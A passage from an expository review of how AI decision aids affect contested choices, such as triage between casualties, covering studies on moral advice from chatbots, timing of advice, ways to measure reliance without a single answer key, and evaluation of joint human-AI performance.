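Suppose the medic suspects that A is bleeding internally. If 60% of casualties with internal bleeding have a rapid pulse, compared with 20% of those without it, a rapid pulse multiplies the odds that she is right by three. The logarithm of this multiplier is positive for facts that support her hypothesis and negative for facts that count against it, so the aid can list both kinds side by side.

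This calculation does not work for the hypothesis that A should come first. Whether he should depends on w, so nobody can say how likely a rapid pulse is if the hypothesis is true. But the aid could test the beliefs behind the medic's choice, such as her estimate that treatment adds 0.40 to A's chance of survival, and show her whether correcting one of them would change the order.

The experimental results are mixed. Le and colleagues report that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it gave no recommendation, though they slightly underused it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy. They had 290 British adults judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision,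 compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

Recommendations did change the kind of mistakes people made. Participants who saw them accepted a theme on less evidence, while those who only explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as people without AI. For an invented participant of moderate skill, the largest shift in the study would raise correct acceptances from about 31% to 44% and false ones from about 7% to 12%. (This assumes a sensitivity and a starting threshold of 1 on the scales that Benk and Miller used.)

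Such a shift matters for contested decisions because how much evidence to require depends on which mistake is worse, which is a value judgement. A surgeon who regularly sees recommendations to operate might start operating on weaker evidence without deciding that unnecessary operations matter less.

Developers have built tools of this kind for medical use, including one for skin-cancer images, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). But evaluative AI is still only a proposal for choices like the one between A and B, because both experiments scored answers as right or wrong. It also takes more effort to use than a simple recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the easier option.

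### Counterarguments and moral advice

An aid could also argue against the operator's first choice, to make her consider what she may have missed. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 people and two trolley dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Participants answered, then read a counterargument from ChatGPT. About 32% reversed their answer when the sacrifice meant diverting the trolley onto another track, and 37% when it meant pushing a man off a footbridge.

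Some of them might have changed their answers even without a counterargument. Participants in the kidney studies often changed their answers when asked the same question again, and Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a counterargument. People who remember their first answer are probably less likely to change it, so the counterarguments may still explain much of the change. Participants who were less confident at the start were more likely to change their answers. General trust in AI did not predict who would change their mind, so a service could not identify the most easily swayed medics by asking whether they trust the aid.

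An aid that always argues the other side could also lead two medics who disagree about A and B to swap sides. The service would be as divided as before, but different casualties would live or die. An aid that gave both medics the best case for each option would avoid this.

People can also follow moral advice from a source that has no consistent view. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT the trolley question in several wordings. It sometimes supported sacrificing one person to save others and sometimes opposed it. They then showed US residents one of its answers before asking for their own. The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas, even when participants knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

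The analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not later identify both the advice and its source. The excluded participants probably paid less attention to the advice, so its effect on ordinary users may be smaller.

The result held when the same team repeated the footbridge version with 1,269 people. That study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), also tested whether ChatGPT's reasons made a difference.

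| ChatGPT's advice | Approved of pushing when it favoured pushing | Approved of pushing when it opposed pushing |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference, which suggests that people may not check an aid's reasons before accepting its conclusion. But every participant received advice, so the gaps of 43 and 54 points combine the effects of two opposite recommendations. Neither experiment measured how far one recommendation moves people from the view they would hold without advice. ChatGPT's answers also date from December 2022, and the researchers note that later versions stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

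Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

Newer models may still give unstable answers to other questions. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Developers should therefore swap the casualties' labels and order when they test a triage aid. If the swap changes the aid's recommendation, they should not let it present arguments for a recommendation.

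An aid that consistently favours one moral approach may have a longer-lasting influence. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one version, and their judgements moved towards its approach. When they answered alone two weeks later, the groups still differed, but the gap had shrunk from about 0.9 to 0.5 standard deviations for rule-based leanings and from about 1.0 to 0.7 for leanings towards the best consequences. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their answers instead of changing their outlook.

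If a triage aid has a similar effect, medics who train with w set at 0.6 might gradually accept that value. A later audit would find more agreement among them, and the service could mistake the aid's influence for independent support for its policy. The service should therefore measure medics' values before they start using the aid.

### Before or after the operator commits

A medic who reads "Treat B first" before she examines A may anchor on the advice, meaning she starts from it and adjusts too little. If she commits to her own view first, she may anchor on that instead.

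The evidence is mixed on whether people should give their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's. In medical imaging, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that clinicians relied less on wrong advice when they made a provisional assessment before seeing it. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised GPT. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% with their usual resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant. In both versions, the software also showed where the two opinions differed, which may have reduced the effect of the order.

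Doctors can still change their minds after committing to a view. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study with simulated patients, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's stated view can push a language model towards a worse answer as well as a better one. If the medic gives her assessment first, the aid should therefore finish its own before it receives hers, because otherwise its agreement would be weak evidence that she is right.

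Committing first also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry decided faster, and about as accurately, when advice came before their own judgement rather than after. The participants were not medical experts, so trained medics may gain less. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a fuller procedure in which eye doctors record their own assessment, sometimes justify it, and then see the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues report that doctors disliked such extra steps.

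Advice can also come too late. Mastrianni and colleagues showed recommendations only after participants had heard all the information about a patient. In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, participants had already answered and moved on by then.

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a fuller display added 20 seconds to each decision. The same delay in triage would add about 13 minutes over forty decisions. A casualty with severe bleeding could die in that time, but the delay would not harm a cancer patient.

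### Choosing a form for fast and slow decisions

For a fast decision, the aid should give one recommendation as early as it can and update it when important new facts arrive. This is reasonable only if the service has openly set w beforehand. The display could still show briefly how the recommendation depends on w, such as "Treat B first. If A's life counts for more than 75% of B's, treat A first." The second sentence should appear only when a value of w the service allows would change the answer. None of the experiments tested a line like this, and services should try it in timed exercises before medics depend on it.

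When a decision is slow, such as how to treat a cancer over the coming months, the doctor has time to record her choice and reasons before she sees the aid's forecasts, which it prepares separately. The aid then shows the predicted consequences of every option in the same units, points out any of her factual beliefs that the records contradict, and gives the best reasons for each option. It should show colleagues' opinions and reasons after this, because a large majority might otherwise end the discussion early. If the aid makes a recommendation, it should do so last and state the values that the recommendation assumes.

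When the decision affects only one patient, the doctor can go through the same display with him and let his values decide.

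## Calibrating reliance without an answer key

A medic may rely on the aid in the wrong cases even if its display is well designed. Her service could ask how much she trusts it, but her answer may not predict how much she relies on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of trust in AI advice. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust.

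The service therefore has to look at her behaviour, but the usual methods need an answer key. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is harder to detect when people ask an AI about ethical questions or life choices, which have no clear standard of correctness.

### The standard measures

In a typical experiment, people answer a question alone, see the aid's advice and then answer again. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, when the advice matches a person's first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement. Reliance can therefore be measured only when the two differ. In those cases, the person may have been wrong and the advice right, or the reverse. Either way, the person can keep their first answer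 or switch to the advice, which gives four possible results.

| First answer | Advice | Person switches | Person keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right

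relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong

Ideally, the rates of AI reliance and self-reliance are both 100%. Someone who always follows the aid scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so researchers need both rates.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the two rates above, which the review calls the appropriateness view. Another ten used a simpler, traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. The remaining two used a dominance view, judging reliance by whether the technology's influence improved or harmed the final decision.

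These views can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person and an aid start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, but the appropriateness view excludes the case. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Researchers have rarely tested these measures on people like medics. Raees and Papangelis also note that the measures mostly assume a fixed right answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice.

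### One medic and two answer keys

Suppose a medic and an aid disagree about which of two casualties to treat first in 40 cases, and she switches to the aid's choice in 25 of them. Two panels of experts then each write an answer key for the 40 cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| | First panel's key | Second panel's key |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the aid was right | 30 | 15 |
| She switched when the aid was right | 21 of 30 (70%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
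| She kept her choice when the aid was wrong | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

By the first key, her reliance is reasonable, though it could be better. By the second, she follows the aid more often when it is wrong (19 of 25 cases) than when it is right (6 of 15). A trainer with the second key might tell her to stop listening to the aid, although her decisions in the 40 cases are the same under both keys. The panels need to disagree on only 15 cases to produce this difference.

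Choosing between casualties A and B, the medic sets w, the weight given to a life with A's disability, at 0.9 and chooses A. The aid sets w at 0.7 and recommends B, but she sticks with A. A panel that sets w at 0.6 would judge that she wrongly ignored good advice, while a panel that sets w at 1 would judge that she was right to keep her own view.

As with learning to defer, neither a majority vote of her colleagues nor the medic's own choices can supply the missing key.

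Counting how often people switch their decisions, without using an answer key, avoids this problem but measures only how much the aid influences them. For example, doctors changed 46% of prescriptions in the intensive-care simulation, but we can't tell from that figure whether the changes made patients safer.

### Splitting the advice into forecasts and values

A service can measure reliance more fairly by separating the parts of the advice that can be checked against facts from the parts that can't. The advice about A and B contains four forecasts (each casualty's chance of survival with and without early treatment) and one value, w. In an exercise, the medic would record her own forecasts, her w and her choice before seeing the aid's. She would then see the aid's forecasts, revise hers if she wished, and make a final choice.

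The service should check both sets of forecasts against outcomes. A common score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, where survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Suppose that, for ten treated casualties with similar wounds, the aid puts each one's chance of survival at 50% and the medic puts it at 70%. If five survive, the aid's average score is 0.25 and hers is 0.29, so the aid did slightly better. If six survive, they tie at 0.25. The service would therefore need far more than ten records for each kind of wound.

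The service can use survival among treated casualties to test only the forecasts for treatment. To test the forecasts for no treatment, it needs records of people who had to wait. Medics don't choose at random who waits, so the service should compare casualties with similar wounds and interpret the results with some caution.

Once the service knows how accurate both sets of forecasts are, it can measure how far the medic should move towards the aid's. Researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

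weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

If she first puts A's chance of survival at 70%, sees the aid's estimate of 50% and settles on 55%, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the aid's estimate, so the weight is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Suppose her estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and the aid's by 10, neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The best weight is then 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.8, so she relied on the forecast almost as much as she should have. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's views about disability.

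The service checks values differently, by comparing the aid's w with the w that should govern the case. That is the medic's own w if the service has left the choice to her, and the service's w if it has set one. If the medic's w governs, the service should use the w it measured before she started using the aid.

The service can then work out whether the medic should have switched by combining the best available forecasts with the governing w and ranking the casualties. In the example above, she and the aid use the same forecasts, and her w of 0.9 puts A first. If w is hers to choose, she should keep A. Suppose that in another case she estimates A's gain from treatment at 0.40, while the aid, which has a better record with such wounds, estimates it at 0.30. Using the aid's estimate and her own w, treating A is worth 0.27, compared with 0.30 for B, so she should switch to B.

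Suppose the aid's forecasts are better than the medic's in all 40 disagreements. Combined with the medic's own w, those forecasts support the aid's choice in 24 cases and hers in 16. If she switched to the aid's choice in 19 of the 24 and 6 of the 16, she switched when she should have 79% of the time and kept her own choice when she should have 63% of the time. If the service had instead set w at 0.7, the same as the aid's, the aid's choice would be right by the service's values in all 40 cases, and she would have switched in only 25 of them.

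These results still depend on values, as the panels' keys did. But anyone can now see which value the service used, who had the authority to choose it, and how the medic's score would change under a different one. A trainer can also see from the six switches in the 16 cases that the medic sometimes gives up her own values when the aid's forecasts give her no reason to.

The service should leave out cases where the forecasts are so uncertain that either casualty could come first, because an error in the forecasts could otherwise look like an error by the medic.

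### Planted cases

Some advice is wrong at every value of w. The service can plant such advice in exercises and count how often medics catch it. For example, the aid could recommend treating casualty C first because its record lists severe bleeding, although the medic can see that he has only a broken finger. If she follows that advice, she has relied on the aid too much.

The exercises should also include cases where the aid is right about something the medic is likely to miss, such as a second wound on a casualty's back. If the aid made only mistakes, a medic who ignored it would get a perfect score.

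A few planted cases can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. A medic who misses 26% of planted errors would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. If she caught 30 in a row, the service could be similarly confident that she misses fewer than about 10%. The service could pool results from many medics to test the display, but it would need a longer series to judge one person.

It also helps to plant pairs of cases that differ only in a feature that should not matter. The service might show a medic the same two casualties twice, some weeks apart, with their uniforms swapped the second time. It should also repeat some cases unchanged, because people sometimes change their minds anyway. If the medic changes her choice in 10% of the identical repeats but 30% of the swapped ones, usually in favour of her own side, the uniforms are probably affecting her decisions.

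The list of features that should not matter has to come from the law or a settled policy. Nationality is a good choice for military triage because the First Geneva Convention rules it out as a basis for priority. A's disability would be a bad choice because medics disagree about whether it should count.

The service should run the same pairs through the aid before medics use it, because a medic who sees only one version of a case can't tell whether a different uniform would have changed the advice.

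### How much each mistake costs

A medic can follow an aid too often, or follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a method that separates these problems and measures how much each one worsens decisions.

Suppose a medic and an AI aid disagree about whether each of 40 casualties is bleeding internally, and scans later show which was right. The aid is right in 80% of the 20 cases with chest wounds but only 30% of the 20 with abdominal wounds. The medic follows it in 15 cases of each kind. The table gives the expected number of correct answers under different policies.

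| Policy | Chest wounds | Abdominal wounds | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Never follow the aid | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Follow it only for chest wounds | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Follow it in 30 cases, chosen as well as possible | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| What the medic did | 13 | 8 | 21 |

The baseline is 22, the better result of always or never following the aid. The benchmark is 30, the best anyone could do by choosing between the medic's answer and the aid's in each case. Choosing well can therefore add at most 8 correct answers, and the method expresses both kinds of loss as a share of those 8:

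reliance loss = (30 − 26) / 8 = 50%

discrimination loss = (26 − 21) / 8 ≈ 63%

Reliance loss comes from following the aid in 30 cases when 20 would have been best. Discrimination loss comes from failing to distinguish the cases where the aid is better from those where she is. The two losses add up to more than 100% because she did worse than the baseline. If she learned which wounds the aid is good at, she would get 5 more answers right even if she followed it just as often.

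Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI's advice more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so telling people to be more sceptical in general would probably not have helped much.

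In a second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even someone who always chose correctly between its answers and theirs would have gained little from the human answers. Low scores in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that people cannot work well with an aid.

The method still needs a right answer for each case, or at least an outcome, and a scoring rule that gives a value to every possible result. It also needs the answer the person gave before seeing the advice, and enough similar cases to estimate whether the person or the AI is better at them. If every case is different, hindsight can make the best choice look more predictable than it was. To address this, Guo and colleagues also group similar cases, which gives a more cautious benchmark.

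For the choice between A and B, the scoring rule must include w. At w = 0.6, treating A first loses 0.06 relative to treating B first (0.30 − 0.24). At w = 1, treating B first loses 0.10 relative to treating A first (0.40 − 0.30). The method can't determine which choice is the mistake, but a service that has set w can apply the method at that value, and one that allows a range can apply it at both ends. If a medic's losses are large at w = 0.8 and vanish at w = 1, she is probably using a different w rather than misjudging the aid.

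The method has one clear advantage over the two standard rates, which count every mistake equally. In a close call, where w is near 0.75, choosing the wrong casualty barely lowers the medic's score.

Another reanalysis supports asking people for forecasts separately. Participants who assessed defendants' risk of re-arrest with an AI's help did better when they gave a probability than when they made a yes-or-no prediction. They were online workers rather than judges, but the result suggests that a yes-or-no answer can leave out some of what a person knows.

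### Errors that people miss

Outcomes can help people correct bad forecasts only if people learn from them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do, in two experiments with 223 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

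| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Patients treated: "high" / "low" sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating: "high" / "low" sensitivity | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label and, at the end, rated it about 20 points more effective for those patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. The researchers measured physicians' views of the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, where those views did not predict how much the labels influenced treatment.

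The labels explain the gap between the two groups of patients, but they may not explain the belief in a useless drug. Earlier research has found that people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no group that saw patients without labels. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental. In real practice, they would also have had information such as the patient's history.

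Even so, the experiments show why experience with an aid may not correct its mistakes. A physician who treats 27 of the 30 "high" patients sees only three go untreated, too few to learn what happens without the drug. By following the labels, she reduces the evidence that could show they are wrong. The same could happen in triage if medics rarely treat the casualties an aid ranks low. A service should therefore compare outcomes across all its medics instead of expecting each one to notice a pattern.

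People may do better when they can check the advice directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked participants to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails, a task that could precede a decision to use force. The participants were 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

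In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

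Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between.

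The cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. This is encouraging, but it also means an undeserved claim of extensive testing could mislead them.

### Good advice that people ignore

Researchers pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, even though ignoring a good forecast can kill a casualty just as following a bad one can. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

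Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and that members of the public did so in 45.1%. If so, under-use was far more common than over-reliance in both groups, and whatever helped cadets resist wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

But these percentages are probably too high. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets completed 1,180 easier trials and received AI advice in about 44% of all trials, so roughly 519 easier trials would have included advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Advice counted as followed only if the cadet switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

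Medical experts sometimes ignore good advice too. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners seemed especially reluctant to accept the AI's assessment, and the researchers suggest that these examiners preferred their own expertise. Some examiners also changed a correct decision to a wrong one even though the AI was right, which could be a reaction against the AI or ordinary wavering.

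People may also stop consulting an aid. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in Nature Medicine of SHAKED, an aid built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in a busy emergency department, where one unit had access to the aid and a parallel unit did not. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the aid fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

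Doctors also used the aid less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁶ ≈ 0.21).

Yesil plausibly blames fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in shifts, or the remaining patients may have had simpler problems. The doctors may have learned when the aid was worth opening, since the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so the aid did not appear to speed up their care.

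Falling use therefore isn't necessarily under-use, because a doctor who doesn't open an aid loses nothing if it would only have confirmed her plan. A hospital could check for under-use by running the aid in the background on the patients for whom nobody opened it. If it would have corrected a mistaken forecast more often late in a shift than early on, doctors are probably missing useful advice when they are tired. They may be right to save their time if it would rarely have changed anything.

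### Training and interface changes

Several changes made reliance on AI more appropriate in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. One was cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Second opinions also helped, as did explanations that reason from general rules to the case. Explanations that gave similar examples or highlighted important features had no clear effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Most of this evidence comes from novices and from only one or two studies of each change.

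Telling people when an aid is accurate may be more useful than explaining how it works. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy were better at judging when to follow it than people who saw a heat map of the words behind its answer. For triage, this suggests telling medics how accurate the aid's forecasts are for each kind of wound, though none of these experiments tested that.

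Better training data can also make an aid easier to judge. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of their aid was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to tell when to rely on it, while people who used the balanced one improved with practice.

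Planted cases could serve as training as well as a test. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), a study of physicians' responses to advice, proposes but does not test a calibration phase in which users work through cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. A service that tries this should include plenty of cases the aid gets right, because Raees and Papangelis found that a poor impression of an AI made reliance less appropriate. It should then test medics on new cases, since they might remember the old ones, and test them again at the end of a long shift.

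## Evaluating joint performance

A medic can rely on the aid in the right cases and still decide no better than the aid would alone. Joint performance is how well the two decide together compared with how well each decides alone, so a service has to test the medic alone, the aid alone, and both together on the same cases. If it doesn't test the aid alone, it can find out whether the aid helps the medic, but not whether the medic improves on the aid's decisions.

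An earlier trial of diagnosis by Goh and colleagues shows what can be missed when the AI is not also tested alone. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, one group using GPT-4 as well as conventional resources and the other using conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of what it could do. Without that third score, the model would have seemed to offer little. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little from it.

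Testing all three arrangements on the same cases takes some planning, because a medic who has already judged a pair of casualties will remember it. Each medic can judge a random half of the cases with the aid and the other half without it. The service can then run the aid alone on all the cases.

### What experiments with known answers show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations so they could average results across different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a medic does. Tasks where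 they created something, such as a text, showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

The result of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, people correctly told fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

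Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

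In the newer analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits having the aid supply forecasts and the medic supply w, the weight given to a life with casualty A's disability. But the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

In small studies, comparing a team with the better of its two members is slightly unfair to the team. Suppose a medic and an aid are each right 80% of the time, and chance typically moves each one's measured accuracy by 2 percentage points. The higher of the two measurements will then average about 81%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will seem about a point worse.

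A bigger difficulty for contested decisions is that all these experiments needed a score. Like the measures of reliance, a score based on one answer key can make a medic seem to harm the team when she only disagrees with whoever wrote the key.

### Scoring against a divided panel

Evaluators can avoid relying on a single answer key by asking a panel of experts and keeping their disagreements. Suppose ten experts judge three cases and split 10–0, 6–4 and 6–4. The table shows three teams' scores on two measures. Under a majority key, a choice is right if most of the panel made it. Average agreement is the share of experts who made the same choice as the team, averaged over the cases.

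| Team's choices | Majority key | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| With the majority on all three cases | 100% | 73% |
| With the minority on the two split cases | 33% | 60% |
| Against everyone on the unanimous case, with the majority on the split ones | 67% | 40% |

The majority key ranks the third team above the second, even though the third team, unlike the second, made a choice that no expert would defend. Average agreement reverses that order, but its scores need some interpreting because the highest possible score on these cases is 73%.

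The teams' scores can be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. When ten experts split 6–4, each of the six agrees with five of the other nine, and each of the four agrees with three, so the average agreement is about 47%. Over all three cases, a typical expert agrees with 64% of the others. The second team's score of 60% is close to that. The first team beats the typical expert by 9 points only because it never takes a minority view, so a developer shouldn't describe that margin as better judgement.

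*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this approach, leaving out one of three dermatologists at a time so that models and individual doctors are compared in the same way. The approach can exclude many cases. Of 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, all three considered the images good enough to judge in 318, and the researchers could reconstruct each doctor's separate diagnoses in only 78 of those. The doctors had been less confident about these 78 than about the other 240, so the results may not hold for easier cases.

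A panel is also a small sample of the experts a service could have asked. Stutz and colleagues, cited in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), address this kind of problem in their work on evaluating dermatology systems under uncertain ground truth. The basic idea is to treat the answer key as uncertain and average a team's score over the keys that might be right.

Suppose that, before the panel voted on the three cases above, every possible split of opinion across the whole profession was equally likely. After a 6–4 vote, there is about a 73% chance that most of the profession agrees with the panel's majority. After a 10–0 vote, the chance is over 99.9%. The first team's expected score against the whole profession's majority is then (100 + 73 + 73) / 3, or about 82%. The second team's is about 52% and the third's about 48%. The first team's lead over the second shrinks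 from 67 points to 30 because much of it came from matching the panel's majority in two close votes.

In dermatology, this calculation can estimate a fact about the patient, who has one skin condition or another. For casualties A and B, it estimates only what most medics would choose, no matter how large the panel is.

The format in which a panel answers can matter as much as its size. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, from response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Suppose ten medics are asked whether to treat patient A or patient B first. Four accept only B, two accept only A, and four accept either. If the form forces a choice, the panel favours B by 8–2 when the four flexible medics all pick B, but favours A by 6–4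 when they all pick A, so the answer key can change even though no medic's view of the case has changed.

With response sets, eight medics accept B and six accept A. The service still has to decide how much support an answer needs. Both answers count as right if it requires half the panel, but only B does if it requires 70%. Guerdan and colleagues treat this threshold as a policy decision, so the service should set it before seeing any team's results.

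Their own experiment compared five commercial language models, of the kind used to grade the output of other AI systems, as judges of whether online comments were toxic. When they checked the models against a single label per comment, as is usual, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. A service that uses a language model to grade thousands of triage plans could make the same mistake, and would then rely on a bad grader to choose its decision aid.

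### Rubrics that accept several plans

Unlike response sets, rubrics can credit parts of a plan. The five management cases described earlier came from a randomised trial in which Goh and colleagues gave some physicians GPT-4 plus conventional resources and others conventional resources alone. Experts wrote the rubrics through a Delphi process, in which people give opinions in rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

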